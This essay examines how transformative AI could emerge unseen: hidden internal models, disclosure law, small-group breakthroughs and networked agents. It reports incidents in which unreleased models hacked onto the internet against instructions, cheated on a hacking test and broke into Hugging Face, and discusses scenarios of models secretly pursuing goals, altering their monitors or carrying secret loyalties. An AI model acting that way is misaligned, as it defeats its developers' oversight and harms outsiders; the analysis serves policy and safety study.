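The danger is that a hidden model could speed up work on its successor, so that each new hidden model arrives sooner than outsiders expect. An intelligence explosion could then begin while the public was still debating an earlier model. A constant delay between building a model and releasing it would matter little.

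### Why a company might not release its best model

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give two commercial reasons for keeping a model internal. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth more than selling access. Second, selling access lets competitors use the model, which is unattractive to a company that expects the first developer of AGI to take most of the market. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has said its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it would presumably keep every earlier model internal.

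Stix and colleagues also expect companies to control internal models less carefully than public ones, because safeguards can make a model less capable and internal failures do less damage to a company's reputation than public ones. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests. A model that helps to train its successor may also need a lot of computing power and access to the company's code. Without firm limits, it could end up with permission to change its own weights or the systems that monitor it. In one of their two main scenarios, a model that secretly pursues its own goals uses this access to gather resources. In the other, the company gains enough power, unnoticed, to disrupt democratic institutions.

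Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of their work was speculative because companies disclosed so little. There is more evidence now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The model had made headlines in May for its mathematical ability. OpenAI had told it to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

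A day later, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It involved guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all of which were cheating on a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). An unreleased model can therefore harm outsiders who have never had access to it.

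The evidence that hidden models greatly speed up research is weaker. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months, and that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. These figures measure how much the companies use their models, not how much sooner the next model will be ready.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

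Daniel Kokotajlo expects the first AGI to remain a closely guarded secret for some months. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He doesn't derive this figure, but he expects the delay to grow because company leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a forced shutdown, and will divide staff into teams that know little about one another's work.

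AGI would make secrecy easier because it could do work that now requires many people. Kokotajlo contrasts this with two Google projects: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Both became public in 2018 after employees objected. A project run mostly by AI systems would have fewer employees who could object.

Kokotajlo's main argument is about safety. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the newest system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He also expects the company to tell the White House, because a president who already supported the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

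He distinguishes between faults that people remain free to find and fix and faults that lead a system to prevent its own correction. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of the second kind, and one could be catastrophic in a system that was more capable than its overseers and had broad access. With openness, ten to a thousand times as much brainpower could go into looking for such faults. His estimates of how likely each kind of fault is add up to 95% and don't match the numbering of his list, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

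There are good reasons for some secrecy. Thieves can learn from an announcement what is worth stealing, and wide access to a model that can find software flaws would help criminals as well as defenders. Openness may also make rivals work faster. Kokotajlo used to oppose it for that reason, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies have, just as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb. This argument is reasonable for a major power, but criminals and small competitors don't have a state's spies and would learn something from an announcement.

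Kokotajlo's compromise is to keep the weights secret and publish almost everything else. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would post its best internal results. It would also publish a safety case explaining why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it openly. The company would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

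The last proposal is the riskiest because ten thousand users are hard to monitor, and a rival could use one account to collect answers and train its own model on them. Publishing scores and a safety case would be much less risky, and would be enough to stop the public judging progress by outdated models. Kokotajlo also concedes that a company might be unable to hide AGI if training required it to learn from millions of customers, although he does not expect this.

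### A few people in control of a hidden system

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that even if the hidden system does exactly what its owners want, they could use it to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work, and it might not refuse.

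"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to successors it helps train or carry it into an army that uses the model. A small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

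Internal deployment is the most direct source of exclusive access to advanced AI. A chief executive who could assign thousands of copies of an unreleased model to plan a takeover would face opponents who had only the public version and might not know that a better one existed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want companies to share powerful capabilities among several parties, keep logs of internal use and let outsiders test models for secret loyalties. Logs are useful only if the person giving the orders cannot edit them, so their value depends heavily on whether anyone in the company can overrule its leaders.

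This scenario needs more than a temporary lead. The hidden system would have to be able to defeat police forces, armies and other companies' models, and nothing publicly known in 2026 comes close. But a successful secret project would reach that point before outsiders could see that it was near.

### How long models have stayed inside

Developers rarely publish when their staff began using a model, so the second column of this table has several gaps. The other dates come mostly from the developers' announcements.

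| System | Earliest known date inside | First disclosed | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve | In use by about May 2024 | 14 May 2025 | Not at the time of disclosure |
| OpenAI's o3 | Not published | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Not published | 20 May 2025 | 1 August 2025, to subscribers |
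| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Not published | 19 July 2025 | OpenAI planned no release at that level for several months |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model of 2026 | By May 2026 | May 2026 | Still unreleased in July 2026 |

GPT-4 is the clearest case of a hidden model, and it stayed hidden for about seven months, which fits Kokotajlo's guess. Stix and colleagues give two more early cases. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording, in late 2022 and first showed it to the public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee also told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. Anthropic released its first Claude model ten months later, over three months after ChatGPT came out. The public got that level of ability sooner than Anthropic had planned because a competitor released it.

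In the later cases, the company instead announces the result and withholds the model. OpenAI published o3's test scores almost four months before it let customers use the model. Such an announcement would end Kokotajlo's gap, but the company still has the model to itself until release. Until then, outsiders know roughly what exists but cannot test it, so they have to rely on the developer's account of how it behaves.

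AlphaEvolve is the best example of a company using AI to improve its own AI development. It uses Gemini models to invent and test algorithms. By the time Google DeepMind announced it, one of its scheduling algorithms had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, freeing 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. Another of its improvements shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google kept the secret for longer than Kokotajlo's range, but the gains were small, and it was hiding a use of its models rather than a much better model.

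As with the secret weapons programmes, the table leaves out anything that is still hidden.

### How such secrets get out

If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any month, fifty insiders have about a 26% chance of at least one leak in six months. With a thousand insiders, the chance is over 99%. Real leaks are not independent, since one alarming event may upset many people at once, but the comparison shows why Kokotajlo focuses so much on how many people know.

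Leaks have already exposed at least one research project early. In November 2023 Reuters reported on Q*, an OpenAI project that some staff considered a step towards AGI. Almost ten months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that press reports traced back to Q*. Outsiders learned from the leak that the project existed, but very little about how well it worked.

Staff turnover spreads more detailed knowledge. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers often move between the leading companies. They can't take the weights with them, but they remember which methods work, and that can save a competitor months of failed experiments. This helps rivals catch up without the public learning anything.

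Investors and customers also push companies towards disclosure. Frontier developers need huge sums for chips, and an impressive model is the best way to raise that money. A company that withholds its best model also risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. This pressure is weaker for a company with patient investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing anything, and a subsidiary of a profitable company like Google can also delay a release.

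### What the law requires, and what companies may withhold

Kwon and Casper find that AI regulation mostly applies when a company releases a system externally. Stix and colleagues compare this with the regulation of new chemicals, pesticides and dangerous biological agents, which starts earlier and may restrict what happens inside the laboratory. American states have begun to close this gap, starting with California.

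The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. They must also describe how they review safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves, and how they protect unreleased weights.

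These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys it. A company could therefore use a much better model internally for a year and confidentially tell the state about its risks, without telling the public that the model exists, how it scores on tests or how much it speeds up research. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the documents it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts where it can. It may not make materially false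 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company of this size.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. A model that escapes control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the harm must generally come from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The break-in at Hugging Face does not obviously meet any of these conditions.

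The law also protects employees who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not list journalists among the people they may tell. An employee who knew only that the company's internal models were far ahead of its public ones would probably not qualify for protection.

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended frameworks must cover internal use and models that circumvent oversight, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Large developers will also have to send the regulator summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months or on another agreed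 schedule, as in California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has followed with Senate Bill 315, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes both states' frameworks as inspired by California's.

In the European Union, companies cannot be sure whether the AI Act applies to models they use only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) analyses four readings of the Act that would cover internally deployed models, and the objections to them. The European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they do so when the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's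 rights in the EU. A secret model that runs part of a chatbot sold in Europe would probably be covered, but one that only designs experiments for its successor, which could matter more, might not be.

CNA reported in mid-September that the United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities before they cause concrete harm. Two proposals would change this. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would directly address the hidden speed-up. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft bill that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but would also stop states from making or enforcing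 laws on AI model development for three years. Depending on its wording, the bill could replace the state duties just described before they have produced much evidence.

### How large a lead could stay hidden

A company's lead over the public can be much larger than its lead over its competitors. Suppose a company keeps a model secret for nine months, and a rival builds an equally good one four months after the first and releases it three months later. The public then sees that level of ability after seven months, while the first model is still secret, but the first company was never more than four months ahead of its rival. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic in 2022.

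AI companies have taken very different amounts of time to match their competitors. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals took about a year to match it convincingly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The announcements came close together partly because of the competition's timing, but neither company can have had a large hidden lead in that kind of mathematics unless it was concealing a much better system.

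A hidden model that speeds up research could widen the lead. If progress is measured in months of work at the ordinary pace, then:

lead after h months = starting lead + (company's speed-up − rival's speed-up) × h

If a company starts four months ahead of a rival and keeps its new model secret for six months, its lead stays at four months when both companies' models speed up research equally. If the hidden model makes the company's research 1.5 times as fast while the rival's stays at the ordinary pace, the lead grows to seven months. A threefold speed-up would increase it to 16 months, or to ten if the rival's own models doubled the pace of its research. Large hidden leads therefore require a large speed-up that competitors do not share, and nothing published so far demonstrates one.

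On this evidence, a company could plausibly stay three to nine months, and occasionally a year, ahead of what the public knows. A hidden lead of more than about six months over its closest competitor is much less likely while several companies have similar staff, chips and methods. A six-month lead could still be decisive if it covered the fastest part of an intelligence explosion.

The estimate for the public also depends on at least one competitor continuing to release its best work. If every leading company kept its strongest models for its own research, the public could fall years behind without any company gaining much on the others. Outsiders would quickly notice if the companies stopped releasing models altogether, but it would be much harder to notice if each company kept selling slightly better versions of its second-best model.

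## A breakthrough by a small group with few resources

Governments and large companies can pay for enormous data centres, so a small group could reach transformative AI before them only if it didn't need one. Defenders of this route describe a scenario in which general intelligence depends on a few undiscovered insights. A handful of researchers find them and write a program that runs on cheap hardware. The program then sets off an intelligence explosion by improving itself, and within days or months it is far more capable than any person. Nobody outside responds in time, because the project looked unimpressive until the last stage.

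The scenario fails if many insights are missing, if they are useless without a lot of computing power, or if others copy them before the group gets far ahead.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky, who had planned since 1999 to build such a program as his seed AI, defended the scenario against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. They debated it again in person in 2011, and the audience was almost evenly split at the end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published the posts and a transcript as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

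Some tools help people improve other tools, so a set of tools can improve one another in a cycle. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to spend millions driving such a cycle and to keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

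Hanson's real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved Engelbart, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

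Yudkowsky replied that the two cases differ in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI that designed better AI would improve the designer itself.

Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than 1, one initial improvement produces 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else runs out. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where physicists added layers of uranium and graphite until each fission caused slightly more than one further fission. He also pointed to human evolution. Our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and evolved fairly quickly, but they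 gave our species control of the planet.

These reasons support a sudden gain, but the gain must also stay with one group. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects with different designs would struggle to exchange what their systems had learned, while Hanson expected ideas to spread. Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks and shared standards keep competitors closer together, and he thought they explained why the gains from farming and industry were shared more evenly than those from the origin of life. He also saw no reason for AI systems to build on their own successes faster than a human team with good tools.

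Each side relied on a few historical cases that only partly resemble AI. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about teams that build tools for people, but his tools did none of the research themselves, as AI might. Evolution shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but chimpanzees couldn't copy that change, while rival developers might be able to copy a breakthrough in AI.

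### What language models have shown

The development of large language models has since partly supported both men's views. In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published the Transformer, the neural network design that nearly all leading language models now use. It was a major insight from a small team, but the team belonged to a large company, and anyone could read the paper.

The Transformer also needed a lot of computing power to show its full value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could explain less than a tenfold gain by removing important innovations one at a time from small models, and they attribute less than another tenfold to innovations they did not test.

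Most of the remainder appears only at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but none of the experiments exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP. If this long extrapolation is roughly right, most of the progress came from two changes, the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of data.

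So a few insights did matter greatly, as Yudkowsky expected. But a group that could afford only small experiments would have seen little of the benefit, and competitors could copy both ideas.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that growth would slow to perhaps 3.5 times a year, partly because developers cannot keep making each run longer.

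*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in compute. Over the period it covers, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Developers differed in skill, and some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Of these figures, the last most favors a talented small group, but such a group would still be far behind a developer with thousands of times its compute. Good training data is also expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, and thinks that better data may explain more of the recent progress than better algorithms do.

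DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. This shows that an efficient developer can cut the computing needed by a factor of ten or more. But DeepSeek's most useful innovations worked best at large scale, and few small groups can spend millions of dollars on one run.

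### How long a small group would take to catch up

Suppose a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, slightly more than Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3, and a small group can afford 10²³. On the chips and prices used earlier, the first run would cost about $280 million and the second about $56,000. The frontier developer has 5,000 times as much compute. If better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a constant factor each year, then:

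years to close the gap = ln(5,000) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

| Efficiency gain per year | Years with the same compute | Years if compute also gets 1.5 times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 60 times | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give the lowest rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, so the small group could need from 2 to 22 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of 8.4 months for the same years, with a narrower 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

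*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports the sixfold rate for modern models, from work published in 2025, but uses only a threefold gain in its conservative calculation. It is also the source for the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale. In an appendix, they got results from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, which they consider quite unreliable.

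The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis tracks, from 2023 to 2025, the least compute any developer had used to reach each of several capability levels. The median rate across levels is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is about 60. Rates for single levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which led one commenter on the full version to call the method unreliable. The same commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result, but withdrew that objection because without them the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. A remaining objection is that newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks. Overall, MIRI expects a rate of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is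 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Even at the fastest of the four rates, the group only reaches a capability that someone else had two years earlier. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, by then the leading developers will be using about 28 times as much compute as at the start, and most of the same improvements in method. Catching up also depends partly on the leaders' work, as in distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, but Google had to train BERT first.

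Small developers have already caught up with old models in this way. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, reports in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that seven years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 with his program nanochat. Byrnes attributes about a factor of six of this saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of about 100 is a gain of 1.9 times a year, well below the lowest rate in the table. At that pace the small group would need about 13 years. A model as small as GPT-2 may understate the gains available to larger ones, because the Transformer's advantage depends strongly on scale.

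### Open-weight models and borrowed computers

A group that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of this wait. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the benchmark. Even 22 months is less than the 2.1 years in the most optimistic row of the table. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on its general capabilities index. The lag changes with each major release, and it depends on companies continuing to give away models that cost them millions to train.

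Such a group also needs far less hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold it. The group could then spend its money on further training. A weaker version of the scenario is therefore possible, in which a few people discover a cheap technique that makes an existing model much more capable. They would have to keep the technique secret, because a large developer could apply it to a better model and use more compute.

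A small group can also borrow computers from volunteers over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training across several sites of one large company. Training across company sites mainly helps organisations that are already ahead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which no small group could pay for.

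Volunteers have much slower connections. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size that way over home connections would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo lets each site process up to 500 batches before the sites combine their results. This cuts communication by up to 500-fold with only a small loss in performance, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one data centre.

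By the end of 2025, the largest of these internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The largest model from such a run so far is Covenant-72B, which about 20 participants trained using eight chips each. It has 72 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so its training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to models people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

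The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to do this within the decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But a network of that size would no longer be a small group, and a decisive new method would be hard to keep secret among thousands of participants.

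### Byrnes's case for a different method

All these figures describe language models, so we can infer little from them about a method that works differently. The strongest recent defence of the small-group scenario is Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a very different, "brain-like" method. Byrnes does not argue in that paper for his prediction about language models, and readers who reject it have much less reason to accept his conclusion.

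Byrnes concludes from the human brain that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that researchers have not found yet. He considers the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. With that same design, people later learned farming, physics and computer programming, none of which our ancestors needed.

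He estimates what the brain computes and concludes that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2 × 10²², which would cost about $11,000 at the prices used above. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, and governments that monitor large data centres would not notice them.

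Byrnes also expects the last stage to be short. He thinks that once the new method does anything that clearly looks like progress towards AGI, superintelligence may be only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years away. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which he thinks also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would come before the system became useful, and whatever got it to human level would soon take it further. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't depend on the AI improving itself, though he thinks it could.

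Byrnes later cited the history of language models as weak evidence for this view. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer, excluding data and engineering, add up to only about a factor of ten. If researchers come close to the limit of a good method fairly quickly, a new one might not need decades of refinement.

### Objections to Byrnes

One argument against this route is that people would probably have found such a powerful method by now, given how much money they could make from it. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The brain proves that a powerful learning method exists, though not that people can find it soon. Byrnes guesses it will take 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows.

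The compute estimate is also open to doubt. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AGI needs massive, brain-scale training compute, and that rewriting code cannot replace it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates a human lifetime of brain activity at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $200,000 of computing, 15 times Byrnes's figure. A small group could still raise that much. But if evolution did much of the learning before birth, a lifetime is the wrong comparison and the requirement could be far larger.

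Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes the most important objection to this route. He expects researchers to find an inefficient version of any new method first. More than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also expects developers to combine the new method with language models and human data, which would make it useful earlier and its improvement more gradual. Chess and Go programs took many years to advance through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond that of the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

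Three hundred times Byrnes's compute figure would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $3.3 million. A well-funded start-up could pay that, so Greenblatt's estimate does not rule out a small group. But needing that much compute would give an advantage to anyone who already owns thousands of chips.

Another commenter argues that the brain may contain about 20 separate innovations, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful. A system with only some of these innovations would then be a weaker or more expensive AGI. Byrnes replies that a partial copy would do nothing that language models can't already do, so large developers would have no reason to notice it until it was nearly complete. He also thinks that imitating people would hold a brain-like system back.

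Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether an early, inefficient version would be useful enough to attract attention. If so, companies with far more chips could adopt the method and overtake its inventors. Otherwise, a small group might well finish first. Experience with language models supports Greenblatt's view, since weak models attracted investment for years before strong ones existed, but Byrnes expects the new method to differ in this respect.

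The inventors would also have to stop publishing in time. Byrnes thinks the researchers most likely to find the method are experimenting with toy models and publishing their results and code. If they published the decisive step, tens of thousands of others could repeat it. If they kept it secret and were well ahead, they could use their lead to test the system carefully, but he expects this to slow the last stage by months at best.

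## Intelligence arising unplanned from networks of machines

On the network route, people connect machines for ordinary reasons, such as sharing documents or dividing up office work, and abilities emerge that nobody planned. Clarke's telephone exchange and Vinge's internet scenario were early versions of this idea. It seemed far-fetched when the parts were telephones and web pages, but many of the parts are now AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. In July 2026, hundreds of such agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, broke into Hugging Face.

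### Three meanings of a network "waking up"

Someone who expects a network to "wake up" may mean that it will become conscious, become a single agent with its own goals, or do things no member can do alone. Any of these could happen without the others. A stock market combines more information than any trader has, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious or wants anything. A corporation can pursue the same aim for decades while its entire staff changes, so some philosophers count it as an agent without supposing it has feelings.

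Consciousness is the hardest of these to establish, because researchers do not agree on a test even for a single machine. Posts in which AI agents discuss their inner lives are poor evidence of consciousness, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings.

A network that was a single agent would keep its goal when its members changed, and would find another way to reach that goal when something blocked it. An experimenter could test for this by removing the members doing one job and seeing whether others took it over. If the activity stopped, the goal probably belonged to those members rather than to the network as a whole.

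Collective ability is the easiest to measure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, use a definition from research on human groups:

result of the group > best result of any member working alone

A group therefore has to do more than beat its average member to qualify. The result also depends on whether the comparison covers one task or many. Suppose one agent scores 90% on law questions and 40% on chemistry, and another has the opposite scores. On an exam that is half law and half chemistry, each gets 65%. A group that sends every question to the right agent gets 90%, which beats both members on the whole exam but only matches the specialist in each subject.

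A network could be transformative through collective ability alone. If it also had goals, it would be harder to control. Consciousness would affect how people ought to treat the network, but would have little bearing on what it could do.

### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, has developed the older version of this idea since the 1990s. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* defines the global brain as the network of people, their computers and stores of knowledge, and the links between them. People supply much of the intelligence, as in Vinge's Internet scenario, but Heylighen also proposed a way for the network itself to learn.

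He borrowed the method from the nervous system, where a connection between two cells gets stronger when both are active together. This is called Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, those connections are replaced by web links, whose strength depends on how often people use them. Heylighen and Johan Bollen published the first algorithms for this in 1996. If many readers went from page A to B to C, the web could add a direct link from A to C without any editor deciding that the two pages were related.

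A link can become popular by luck, even if it is no more useful than the alternatives. Suppose a page has two equally useful links, each starting with a strength of 1. Every click adds 1 to a link's strength, and readers choose between the links in proportion to their strengths. In the long run, the first link's share of the clicks is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one link ends up with more than 90% of the clicks.

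PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* describes a later model that partly corrects this. People and devices pass problems and opportunities along weighted links, and a link gains weight when someone benefits from what arrives through it, which is closer to real learning. But something that benefits one participant, such as a successful fraud, can harm the rest.

In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected purpose-built AI programs spread across the internet to do much of the thinking, and relied less on the web organising itself. This makes the route more plausible but also more planned, because someone first has to build the programs.

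Search engines and recommendation systems now do something close to what Heylighen proposed, since they adjust what people see based on what others clicked on. Companies designed these systems and chose what they should maximise. The systems have made the web far more useful, but after more than twenty years there is no sign that the web as a whole has goals of its own.

### Why connections are not enough

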